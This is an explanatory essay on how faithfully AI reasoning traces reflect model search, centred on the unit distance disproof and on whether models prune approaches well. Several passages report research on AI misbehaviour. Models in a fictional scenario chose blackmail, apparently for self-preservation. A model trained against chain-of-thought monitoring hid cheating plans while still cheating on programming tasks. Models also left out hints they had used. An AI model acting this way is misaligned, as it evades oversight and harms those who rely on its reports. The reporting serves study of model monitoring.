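The biggest difference between people and models may be how long a revision lasts. A mathematician who gives up on an approach usually remembers doing so, and the memory can put them off it for years. Remembering can also help, as when ideas from Gowers's failed work on Banach spaces later solved other problems. A model's revision normally lasts only as long as the text that contains it. A new run starts with the same weights, and so the same expectations, unless someone gives the model notes from the last run or trains it on the results.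 This wastes work, but it also keeps a mistaken rejection in one run from affecting the next.

Another attempt also costs less with a model than with a person. In TasteVal, an average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, including salary. In the earlier example of a searcher deciding when to stop, a difference that large would justify accepting about 15 more failures before giving up.

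None of these experiments tested the effects of reputation or fatigue. Both probably affect mathematicians, who may spend years trying to refute a famous conjecture, fail, and have little to show for it. Tsimerman mentioned time and effort as reasons for setting aside the approach that later worked. A model has no career and does not get tired, but a long trace gives it more text to misread and more early mistakes to build on. Training may also give it something like a concern for reputation. Hiremath and Hiremath suggest that people who rate answers prefer confident ones, so a model trained on those ratings learns to sound sure.

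The most common human error in Schoenfeld's recordings was to stick with the first plan. Models do this too. In the failed attempts that *TuringSpace* examined, they usually questioned a wrong early belief but seldom gave it up. The studies of underthinking found that models also make the opposite mistake of leaving a good approach after a few sentences. The closest parallel in Schoenfeld's research is a student who decides after a few minutes that a problem is impossible. These similarities don't establish a common cause. Models may have picked up human habits from the writing they were trained on, but they also build on their own earlier output, which could be enough to keep them on their first idea.

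### Which changes count as belief revision

When a model seems to change its mind, the change may be in what it writes, in its hidden states or in what it does next, and any of these can change without the others. A model can write that an approach is hopeless and return to it a page later, as R1 did with its wrong seating count. Its hidden states can indicate that an answer is correct while it continues checking. It can also switch approach without new evidence about either one because someone has changed the probability of the word "alternatively", as Wang and colleagues did.

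People show a similar gap between what they say they are doing and what they do. The chess players said they were looking for a better move, and probably believed it, but their eyes stayed on the old one.

The term "belief revision" fits best when something the model has learned changes an internal estimate, and that estimate changes what the model does. A written verdict, a hidden signal or a change of direction isn't enough alone. The verdict may have no effect on the next step, and a probe may detect a signal that the model doesn't use. A rational searcher may also leave an approach that it still considers more likely to be sound than the alternative. To test for belief revision in this sense, researchers would have to find the estimate, change it directly and see whether the model then kept or dropped the approach.

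A model can meet this definition without writing anything. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that a decisive part of the reasoning often happens in hidden states before it appears in the text, and cites experiments in which adjusting a few internal features improved a model's answers. Lee and colleagues showed that an internal signal controls how a model checks its answers, which meets part of the definition. They didn't show that a model keeps a credence in an approach and lowers it after each failure.

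A model can revise its beliefs while it reasons even though its weights stay fixed. One objection is that the model is the same function throughout, and its later answers differ only because its input has grown. But an ideal Bayesian reasoner is also a fixed rule applied to growing evidence, since its beliefs at any time follow from its initial probabilities and what it has learned so far. Fixed weights do explain why a model's revisions are lost when the text is removed from its input.

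The objection that the model may contain no single estimate to revise is harder to answer. He and colleagues avoid the question by using "belief" only for what a model's output expresses. Subhnil and colleagues trained two probes in different ways to predict success from the same hidden states. One tended to rate traces with a fatal step above those from which the model could still recover, and the other tended to do the opposite. If the hidden states contained one clear estimate that guided the model, the probes should at least agree on which traces look better. They may have disagreed because one was a poor probe, or because the model has many partial signals and each probe combines them differently. In the second case, researchers construct the estimate from the model's states, and the model itself may have nothing that corresponds to it.

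## What a visible reasoning trace shows about the search

On page 23 of OpenAI's unit distance document, the model rejects CM fields with the words "No good." Written verdicts like this are the only evidence outsiders have of how the model pruned that search. Treating them as a record of the search requires four assumptions, any of which can be false while the others are true: that the model wrote the published text, that the text reflects the computation behind it, that writing it helped produce the answer, and that the published trace resembles the ones that stay private.

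A trace's faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and a trace can be useful without being faithful. In the number puzzle, where the aim is to get from 2 to 14, a model might write that 4 looks more promising than 5 and then write 4, 7, 14. The numbers help because the model uses each one to work out the next. But the remark about 4 may not explain why the model doubled first. It may have done so only because many puzzles in its training text start that way.

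### How OpenAI made the unit distance document

The document is a rewritten summary of the model's chain of thought. Two human experts produced it using Codex, another OpenAI model, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* Codex also helped improve the exposition of the published proof, according to a footnote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*.

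Abridging may have removed some approaches, so the number in the document is only a minimum. Rewriting can turn a hesitant sentence into a firm one, or add a "so" that links a reason to a decision when the original didn't connect them. The document's one-sentence abstract doesn't describe what the editors changed.

The 125-page document evidently still contains some of the clutter, since pages 120 and 121 give the same pair of formulas three times. Readers can check those formulas regardless of who worded them, but they can't tell how long the model spent on an idea or how often it hesitated.

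OpenAI still keeps its models' raw traces private, and Quanta Magazine reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic do the same. Most experiments on traces therefore use open-weight models, whose full traces researchers can read, cut short and edit. Two of these models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, come from OpenAI.

### Search logs from the wrong maze

Nobody can mechanically check a long trace in ordinary prose, so Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies AI planning at Arizona State University, worked with colleagues on traces that a program can check. In *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), they trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a log of a search through it, including dead ends, and a correct path. The logs came from A*, a standard algorithm that guides its search by always choosing the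 square with the lowest total of distance travelled and estimated distance to the goal.

A model trained without logs solved 10.0% of new mazes, and one trained with logs solved 79.9%. The researchers then shuffled the logs, so that each maze came with the log of a search through a different maze. A model trained on these solved 83.3%, although none of the logs it wrote was valid for the maze it was solving. When they repeated the comparison with models trained on cave-like mazes, the model trained on shuffled logs solved 95.4% of mazes from an unfamiliar kind of cave, and the one trained on matching logs solved 62.1%.

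A model can write what looks like a record of a search and then give a correct path that the recorded search could not have found.

Training on correct answers did not reliably increase the share of valid logs. When Valmeekam and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the cave model trained on correct logs, its accuracy on familiar caves rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of valid logs fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the other model trained on correct logs, about 98% of logs on familiar mazes remained valid. Kambhampati's group argues in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) that there is little reason to expect such training to improve validity, because it only favours text that ends in a correct answer.

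In 2024, researchers at New York University showed that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. A model does some computation for every token, so even meaningless tokens let it do more before it answers. One of the researchers, William Merrill, told Quanta Magazine that there is no guarantee a chain of thought "has to be meaningful in any sense". But a dot looks the same whatever the model has just worked out, so it can't record an intermediate result the way a written number can.

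### When the content of the trace matters

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), Puduppully, Iyer, Kambhampati and colleagues tested this on problems that need many intermediate results. They trained models with 124 million parameters on computer-generated word problems. One problem asks how many organs a salt marsh contains, given facts about the manatees in each marsh and the organs in each manatee. It also gives the number of walruses in each estuary, which the solver should ignore. The quantities each step should use are known exactly, so a program can check the whole trace.

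The models trained on problems of up to 15 operations. Always answering zero would have been right about 15% of the time.

| Traces used in training | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 operations | 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| Correct, with the first tenth of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% |
| Correct, with the first 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
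| Taken from other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

The first column consists mostly of short problems, which the models could usually solve without a trace. On problems with 15 operations, correct traces quadrupled accuracy, while traces from other problems did not improve it. So the maze result doesn't hold for every task, even among small models.

The scrambled traces had the right names and numbers, but in an order that no reader could follow. Scrambling a tenth of the sentences made almost no difference, though scrambling more did real damage. The first result suggests that a model can use text as storage even when the text isn't a readable argument.

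Even the model trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid ones. Of its correct answers, 0.5% had an invalid trace at 15 operations and 31.6% did at 23, well beyond anything in its training. In more than half of those invalid traces, a reader could not find an error without going back to the problem. For example, a step might use the number of manatees where it should use the number of salivary glands, which makes no difference to the answer if both are 21.

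In the same experiments, the model trained on correct traces saw no unnecessary steps in training, and at 15 operations 99.9% of its own traces had none either. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that worked out every quantity in the problem, only 40.2% of its own traces had no unnecessary steps. The first model's near-perfect pruning may therefore reflect its training traces rather than any judgement about what to leave out.

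They also asked the original model about a different quantity in the same problem. In problems of 20 operations, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In versions with more irrelevant facts, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Most of the extra steps led towards the quantity in the original question. More than 90% of the traces still had no unnecessary steps, so the model was selecting its steps to some extent. But the absence of detours may show only that the model learned from traces without them.

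### Changing one step at a time

Researchers can test whether a reasoning step affects the answer by changing the step. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* for eleven open models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. They slightly altered the numbers in a step and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The step's score was the average size of the two changes. For example, a step would score 0.08 if altering it lowered the probability from 0.90 to 0.80 in the first test and from 0.30 to 0.24 in the second.

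On MATH, a collection of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps largely preserved its accuracy, while deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Some of the decorative steps were checks. In one example, the researchers corrupted the earlier numbers but left a correct check in place, and the model did not use the check and gave a wrong answer.

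These edits suit calculations better than decisions about strategy, which may contain no numbers. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used a method that works for both. They took 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten hard problems. For each sentence in a trace, they had the model continue 100 times from just before that sentence. When the model wrote something with a different meaning in its place, they compared the answers it went on to reach with those it reached after the original sentence.

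Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt, including those that went back on an earlier step, changed the final answer more than calculations did. When the researchers instead stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer at once, calculations had the largest effect. These results are consistent because once a trace includes a plan to, say, convert a number to base 10, the conversion will almost certainly follow. The calculation changes the answer the model can give at that moment, but the plan determines which steps come next. The sentences in which the model takes up or drops an approach therefore seem to matter, at least in this model.

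But the reasons it gives for those decisions may not matter. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a fictional scenario in which models sometimes chose blackmail, apparently to protect themselves. Sentences that set out the plan affected the decision more than sentences about self-preservation, which had almost no effect.

The study also found that models often return to an idea after a researcher deletes it, so deleting a sentence once can make it look less important than it is. Sentences written by hand or copied from other traces had little effect on decisions, while replacements that the model generated in context had a much larger effect. Experiments that edit traces artificially, including the one in which Zhao and colleagues altered numbers, may therefore underestimate how much the text matters.

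Macar and colleagues also examined multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. They chose traces in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then gave parts of those traces to the same model without the hint. The more of a trace the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer. The hint had influenced many small choices in the trace. Across all the traces they collected, the word "wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint, so something a model never mentions can affect how readily it backtracks.

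According to *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), an earlier study found that when reasoning models had demonstrably used a hint, they mentioned it only 25% to 39% of the time.

### When the model settles on an answer early

A model may settle on an answer internally while still appearing to weigh the options in its text. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the text DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b had written at each point with the information in the models' hidden states. They used a language model to judge whether the text so far indicated a final answer, and a probe to predict that answer from the hidden states.

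On fairly easy multiple-choice questions that mainly test recall, the probe could often identify the answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, predictions from R1's text and from its hidden states improved at nearly the same rate as the trace went on. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between these two rates, with 0 meaning no difference. For R1, it was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For gpt-oss-120b, the two figures were closer together, at 0.435 and 0.227.

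Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared mostly in responses where the probe also detected large shifts in confidence, which suggests that they often reflect real uncertainty. But the study found no consistent match between the step where a model wrote that it was changing its mind and the step where its internal confidence shifted. The word "wait" in a trace may therefore not show when the model changed its mind.

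Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point where the answer settles. They cut traces after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. They kept only traces in which reasoning had made the model much more confident of its final answer. Usually one sentence produced most of the increase in confidence. On average, gemma-4-26B-A4B-it reached that sentence after 13% to 23% of the trace, depending on the task, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The models often kept questioning and rechecking the answer after that, with little effect on it.

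The text before that point mattered a great deal. When the researchers altered 20% of the numbers in that part of gpt-oss-20b's traces, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers after it. The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because in the second case the model could still read the undamaged derivation. A proper check that finds no mistake would also leave the answer unchanged, so Zhao and colleagues' example of an ignored check is better evidence that some checks do nothing.

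In many of gpt-oss-20b's traces, the model was confident of a different answer before it reached the final one. Those traces were more than twice as long as the ones that went straight to the final answer. So when a model changes direction in its written reasoning, the answer it would give can change too.

All these experiments used questions with short answers. A model can't settle a proof of many pages in advance in the same way, but it could settle whether to prove a conjecture or look for a counterexample. *Committed Before Reasoning* describes experiments by Cox and colleagues (2026) in which a probe could usually predict a model's final answer before it wrote any reasoning, and changing the internal signal reversed the answer in more than half of cases. The unit distance model may have favoured a counterexample from the start, but testing this would require access to its hidden states.

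### What happens when training scores the reasoning

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without scoring the content of its reasoning, so the model had no incentive to hide anything in it. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that such training probably doesn't encourage faithful traces either. Scoring the reasoning can make the traces less faithful.

In *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model during training when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model learned to keep such plans out of its reasoning but still often cheated. Baker and colleagues therefore advise against training that puts strong pressure on the chain of thought.

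Companies have also scored models' reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the programs scoring some of OpenAI's recent models during training had access to the models' chains of thought, and that Anthropic has made the same error. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

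Penalizing written detours during training could also make the trace less reliable as evidence about pruning. The trace might contain fewer dead ends because the model has learned to choose better, or because it has learned not to write them down.

### Reasons to take the text seriously

A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so it has to write down intermediate results when a calculation has many dependent steps. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists an estimate by Woodruff and colleagues (2026) that, without written reasoning, frontier models have an even chance of solving problems about three minutes long. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture is far beyond that, so the model that produced it almost certainly depended on much of what it had written.

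The mathematics in a trace can also be checked without knowing anything about the model. If a calculation shows that a construction has too few unit distances, the construction fails, regardless of why the model wrote the calculation or who edited it afterwards. A mathematician can therefore use the trace to find dead ends without knowing whether it faithfully records the model's reasoning.

Quanta Magazine asked Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, whether the unit distance proof had relied on anything outside the chain of thought, such as Lean. He answered that OpenAI had released the chain of thought and that "the model is reasoning like a human would". The document is weak evidence that the model reasons like a human, since two people helped write it, but it is better evidence that the model could complete a long argument without an outside checker.

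Kambhampati calls what these models do "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to the former. On this view, the words in a trace work like mumbling to jog one's memory, making the model more likely to produce something useful from its training, and their meaning may hardly matter. Kambhampati also argues that describing each step of a solution before giving it is much harder for a language model than guessing the solution.

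If the words in a trace only help the model recall related material, related but incorrect words should often work nearly as well as correct ones, as they did in the mazes. In word problems with 15 operations, traces from other problems were useless despite having the right format and vocabulary, even when the number of operations matched. The lightly scrambled traces fit Kambhampati's view better, because the right names and numbers were enough even in the wrong order. But accuracy fell sharply as the scrambling increased, so on long problems the order of the steps mattered too. Approximate retrieval may describe how a model comes up with an idea, but it doesn't explain as well how the model then works through a long calculation.

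Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, accepts that writing out reasoning improves models' results, but says that the text may not faithfully reflect how a model reached its answer and that much of it can be removed. She compares reasoning models to AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, which is useful although nobody knows exactly how it reaches its predictions. Mathematicians can likewise check a proof without knowing how the model found it. But a correct proof doesn't show why the model dropped each approach, which readers need to know to judge whether it prunes well.

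### From small open models to the strongest ones

Every researcher who spoke to Quanta Magazine acknowledged that negative findings, especially those from small open models, may not apply to the latest commercial ones. Bubeck said a well-known critical study by Apple had found a quirk of training that does not affect models from GPT-5.5 onwards.

The percentages are the least likely findings to carry over to frontier models. A model with 124 million parameters, trained on only one kind of word problem, is weak evidence of how often a frontier model's correct answers come with invalid reasoning. Even among the open models, the point at which the answer settled varied widely.

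There is also no simple trend with model size. Zhao and colleagues found that larger models generally wrote fewer decorative steps, but about 35% of the steps by Kimi-K2.6, one of the strongest open models they tested, were still decorative. Boppana and colleagues found that larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family tended to settle on answers earlier on the same questions. A stronger model may therefore write fewer decorative steps on problems that are hard for it, but more on problems that have become easy.

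The small experiments show that a useful trace can be invalid, and that a correct answer doesn't guarantee a valid trace. These findings are reasons to test the strongest models, but they can't replace those tests. The companies that own those models have the raw traces and hidden states, so they could repeat most of these experiments.

### The traces nobody publishes

Even a complete and faithful trace would describe only one run. OpenAI tried its model on a collection of Erdős problems and published the trace from one it solved. Daniel Litt, one of the mathematicians who checked the proof, writes in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that the best autonomous AI mathematics so far has come from trying whole lists of problems and solving some of them. Readers therefore see the model's habits on problems where they worked.

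Suppose a model returns to a rejected idea in 80% of its successful runs and 80% of its failed ones. If only the successes are published, readers will see such a return in about 80% of them and may conclude that persistence led to the proof. They would also need to see the failed runs to learn that returning to rejected ideas made no difference.

The unit distance problem is unusually well suited to this comparison because OpenAI's model solved it in only about half of its runs at the largest budget. The failed runs would show whether the model also rejected CM fields in those attempts and, if so, whether it returned to them. Bogdan and colleagues' design, which uses one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, would work well here.

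### Sorting claims about one decision

The model changes its approach in the last pages of the unit distance document, which makes a good test case. The proof needs an infinite tower of number fields, each containing the one before. On pages 117 to 119, the model outlines a complete argument using a 2-tower, in which the degree grows by powers of 2. It then lists complications, including "possible Wang-type nuisances", and writes, "Try changing the tower prime instead." The rest of the document uses a 3-tower.

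Every version of the fields in the tower has to be real. In a 2-tower, an extension can make a real version complex, so the argument has to rule this out. This can't happen in a 3-tower, because complex conjugation would give the extension a symmetry that undoes itself when applied a second time, and a group whose size is a power of 3 has no such symmetry.

| Claim | Does the document support it? |
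|---|---|
| The document contains an argument with a 2-tower and then one with a 3-tower. | Yes. Both are on the page. |
| The model wrote them in that order. | Probably, but the editors could have moved or merged passages. |
| The text gives a reason for the change. | Yes. It lists the complications of a 2-tower. |
| A 3-tower avoids the problem with real versions. | Yes. Anyone can check the argument. |
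| The 2-tower was a dead end. | No. The mathematicians' simplified proof uses one. |
| The complications caused the model to switch. | No. The text may explain a choice that the model had already made. |
| The model considered no other way to avoid the complications. | No. The editors may have cut one, or the model may never have written it down. |

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* calls the reason for using a 3-tower unclear. It mentions the line about "nuisances" and adds that 2-towers are in fact slightly simpler to write about.

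Someone with the model and its original trace could test whether the complications caused the switch. They could restart the model 100 times from just before the list of complications, prevent it from raising them, and count how often it still changed to a 3-tower. If it switched just as often without them, the written reason probably had little to do with the choice. The count could not show that the model considered nothing else, because it may have rejected an alternative without writing about it.

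## Do models prune well, or do they try more?

In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, a blog post of 12 August, Gowers (2026) guesses that language models tend to succeed by trying more ideas rather than by choosing better ones. The ideas are not necessarily new, and the models try a lot of them until they get lucky. He reasons that the models know enough mathematics to probably find any solution that uses a fairly standard argument. They also work much faster than people, so they can fail many times before they succeed. If he is right, people would still be better at problems that require digging deeper and deeper until the solution appears.

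Experts' reactions give this guess some support. Gowers has noticed that experts are often amazed when a model solves a problem, but decide on closer inspection that the approach wasn't very novel and that a suitable expert could have found it with a small hint. Thomas Bloom made a similar point in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, writing that AI often gets its most surprising results by persisting with approaches that a person might dismiss as not worth the time.

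On this account, people prune most of the search tree because they have a "nose" for whether they are making progress, which models may lack. When Gowers discussed open problems with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro, it often suggested approaches that sounded promising until he thought about them carefully. It would also report that it had reduced his question to a narrower one, which he found encouraging until it had happened five times with no obvious progress.

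He gives two reasons why the ability to recognise promising directions might not develop just because models get larger. Mathematicians tidy up their proofs before publishing them, so the training text contains few examples of fruitful and fruitless directions. A model that can search quickly also needs to prune less ruthlessly than a person does. Its methods might be extremely inefficient by human standards without anyone having noticed yet. If so, people will keep an advantage longest on problems whose search tree is deep and has many branches, where even a fast computer needs good pruning.

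Gowers hedges all of this. He thinks models may well learn to judge which approaches are promising within a year or two, and says he does not expect a lasting class of problems where people do better. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* criticises another outlet for nonetheless summarising his post as calling models strong calculators but poor creative thinkers.

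His opinion of the models had been rising for months. On 8 May he wrote in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026) that the model had produced a piece of PhD-level research in about an hour with no serious mathematical input from him. Later that month, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, he bet that progress would not level off soon. He also saw no obvious sign in the unit distance chain of thought that the model explored ideas less efficiently than people do, although he acknowledged that there might be a lot more thinking behind each written step.

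In the August post, written before this year's largest results, Gowers reasons that if models were better than everyone at everything, their speed would have produced "much more of a flood of results". Less than two months later, OpenAI released hundreds of papers at once. His remark is now out of date, but the release doesn't settle whether models prune well or try more, since we would expect a flood of results from either good judgement at high speed or trying a great many things.

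### Counterexamples and theorems

By August, the most famous results from language models were nearly all examples or counterexamples. Gowers lists the unit distance problem, the Jacobian conjecture, and two of OpenAI's August results, on sofic groups and Ramsey numbers. This pattern could suggest that models can guess objects until one works but can't construct an argument that covers every case.

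Gowers doesn't draw that conclusion, partly because mathematicians look for objects whatever they are trying to prove. In a proof by induction, for example, they may look for a stronger statement that is easier to carry from one step to the next. Logical form doesn't separate theorems from examples either. Vinogradov's theorem says that every odd number above some limit is the sum of three primes. Strictly speaking, it asserts that such a limit exists, but nobody would call the limit an example.

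People's expectations also matter. One version of the Ramsey problem asks how many triangle-free graphs it takes to cover every connection among *n* points. If each graph splits the points into two sides and only connects points on opposite sides, 25 points need five graphs. Dividing the points into five groups of five reduces this to four, because two triangle-free graphs can cover the connections between groups and two more can cover those inside them. Gowers once tried to find coverings with even fewer graphs, which turned out to be the right direction. He weakly expected a result like OpenAI's, which was a counterexample for people who had thought that no covering could do fundamentally better.

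Later counts don't suggest that models depend on counterexamples more than people do. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. They also made up about a fifth of OpenAI's October release (78 of 372), according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The best-known results since August include proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to approximate the answers to many optimisation problems.

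These results weaken the pattern that Gowers attributed to the way models search. His account of that search could still be right without the pattern, because a model can also find a proof by trying many things.

His list of ways to look for an example gives a more direct test. He thinks models should be good at checking standard examples, picking objects at random, showing that a typical object works, and building an object piece by piece to meet a list of easy conditions. Three other methods need more judgement about whether an approach is making progress. One is to specify almost nothing about the object at first and add properties as the argument needs them. Another is to try to prove that no such object exists and learn from where the proof fails. The last is to guess, diagnose what is wrong and guess again.

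In the unit distance search, the model assumed that suitable fields existed and only then looked for them, a clear case of adding properties as they were needed. This is one case, from a problem the model solved, but it counts against the idea that models succeed only with methods that require little judgement.

Finding a counterexample can require judgement too. The Jacobian conjecture was, roughly, that a polynomial formula in several complex variables that is reversible near every point is reversible as a whole. In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions, found using Claude Fable 5. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes an assessment that the counterexample was "highly unlikely" to have been "located by brute force". In *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier writes that the model seems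 to have combined a learned intuition with extensive computational search.

### Learning from failed attempts

Published proofs leave out most of their dead ends, but not all. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Sawin and Tsimerman describe how someone could start down the right path and give up. Such accounts are rare and usually appear after someone has found the answer.

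The main objection is that reasoning models don't learn only from published text. Gowers says that mathematicians pick up research largely "by doing rather than emulating", and reinforcement learning is also learning by doing. It can teach a model some pruning even when it rewards only correct answers.

Models learn least from reinforcement learning on problems where every attempt fails, which are also the problems where good judgement about what to try would be most useful. A mathematician who fails for a year may still learn why the approach could never have worked. Reinforcement learning therefore weakens Gowers's premise more for moderately difficult problems than for those with deep, heavily branching search trees, which his conclusion is about.

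### Speed against depth

The argument about incentives also needs qualifying, because a model can try an approach with little effort, but its total computation is limited. If training caps the length of each attempt, as DeepSeek's did, an attempt that uses all its tokens on dead ends never reaches an answer, so it gets no reward for one. Any such cap rewards economy on problems where the model would otherwise run out of tokens, but there is little pressure to be economical on problems it can finish comfortably. Since each approach takes so little effort to try, it may be sensible for a model to try more of them and prune less than a person would.

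A model's speed could hide poor pruning. Suppose a mathematician follows an average of 1.2 choices at each step, and a model follows 1.5 but works 1,000 times as fast.

| Steps to the proof | Lines the mathematician follows | Lines the model follows | Which finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 58 | The model, about 100 times sooner |
| 31 | 285 | 287,000 | About equal |
| 60 | 56,000 | 37 billion | The mathematician, about 650 times sooner |

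The numbers are invented, and neither searcher would have a realistic chance of solving a 60-step problem. But anyone who compared the two only on problems of up to 20 steps would see the model win every time and have no reason to suspect that it pruned worse.

By the same arithmetic, with 30 choices at each step, an exhaustive searcher that becomes a million times faster can look only about four steps further ahead. A model that finds a long proof must therefore be discarding nearly everything it could write. It is still unclear how its pruning compares with a good mathematician's.

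### What the October manuscripts cost

Announcements of solved problems rarely include the information needed for that comparison. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call them "a numerator without a denominator", because nobody outside the company knows how many problems the model failed to solve. They also cite Terence Tao's complaints that companies often leave out the number of attempts, the computation used and the amount of help from people.

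OpenAI, for example, said that each of its ten results in August cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

In its 6 October release, OpenAI said it had given an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems. It published 722 papers with solutions or progress on 372 of them, or 9.3%. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 fully solved, or about 6% of the original list, and that another 27% are special cases. The company soon withdrew three proofs, and 14 others needed repairs.

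OpenAI says almost all the results came from one agent working from one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation on average. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000, which they say rules out swarms of 10,000 agents. If the failures cost about as much as the successes, OpenAI spent $1,100 to $11,000 per problem on which the model made progress.

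A budget of 1 million to 20 million tokens is too small for anything like exhaustive search, but it leaves room for a lot of trial and error. If a model needs 10,000 tokens to judge whether an approach is worth pursuing, it can consider 100 to 2,000 approaches. Only ten of the proofs came with their prompts and a compressed summary of what the model had tried, so outsiders can't count the approaches tried for the rest.

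A benchmark gives cleaner figures for publicly available models. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom chose the 68 conjectures that seemed hardest and most interesting from the 652 problems on his website that were open in August. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300, and had to write a complete Lean proof or disproof. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures (3%), and the other four models solved none.

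By 29 October, people and models had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's page, credits OpenAI's October release with many of them. If those proofs took about the average amount of computation for the release, the unreleased model did much better than Astra with a similar amount. That would suggest that it chose better approaches and didn't only try more of them. But OpenAI may have used more computation on these problems than on others, and the benchmark's models also had to use part of their budget to write Lean.

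People can also do some of the pruning through their prompts. Willison reports that when Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens this summer to look for weaknesses in cryptography, its prompts reminded Claude that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". That instruction steers a model away from easy branches.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the division of labour is much less clear. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This suggests that Alpöge had kept up, or led, for much of the way, but it doesn't show who chose the approach or how many other approaches they dropped. Alpöge published a four-page account with the Lean code and held back a 250,000-page AI-written draft. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) reports that Alpöge considered the draft "slop". Even the draft might not record the search, since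 it would be a version of the proof.

### One success rate, two explanations

Two models can work very differently and both have a success rate of 9.3%. One might use excellent judgement to pick a single approach to each problem and be right 9.3% of the time. Another might try 98 approaches to each problem, each with a one in a thousand chance of working, and also solve 9.3% of the problems. They could also use the same number of tokens, if the first spent longer on its one approach.

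The choice of problems makes the rate even harder to interpret. A list with more easy problems would give a higher rate without any change in the model. A list of open problems also leaves out everything that mathematicians have already solved, including the problems where their pruning worked best. If people and models prune equally well but make different mistakes, the model will solve some of the problems that people left open. It will then seem to prune better than people do, because the list excludes the problems that people solved and the model couldn't have.

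In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Daniel Litt suggests how such leftovers arise. The people working on a problem may have settled on a poor approach or a mistaken belief about the answer, or the solution may need ideas from a field most of them don't know. In the first case, a model could succeed because it prunes less or is less attached to the mistaken belief, while in the second it would mainly need breadth.

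Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative. Extra search didn't make up for weaker guidance in AlphaProof, and repeated attempts didn't make up for using a smaller Gemini model in the tests by Tsoukalas and colleagues. Both results suggest that more attempts alone aren't enough. They don't show how the stronger models compare with mathematicians. A stronger model may also know more or calculate more accurately, which would raise its success rate without better pruning.

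### How long a hint would an expert need?

Gowers has also proposed a way to measure how hard a proof is to find. He explains it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, and credits discussions with Jacob Loader, Marco dos Santos and Anand Tadipatri. The idea is to ask for the shortest hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. If the hints take *k* bits to write down and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is something like

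```
2^k + t
```

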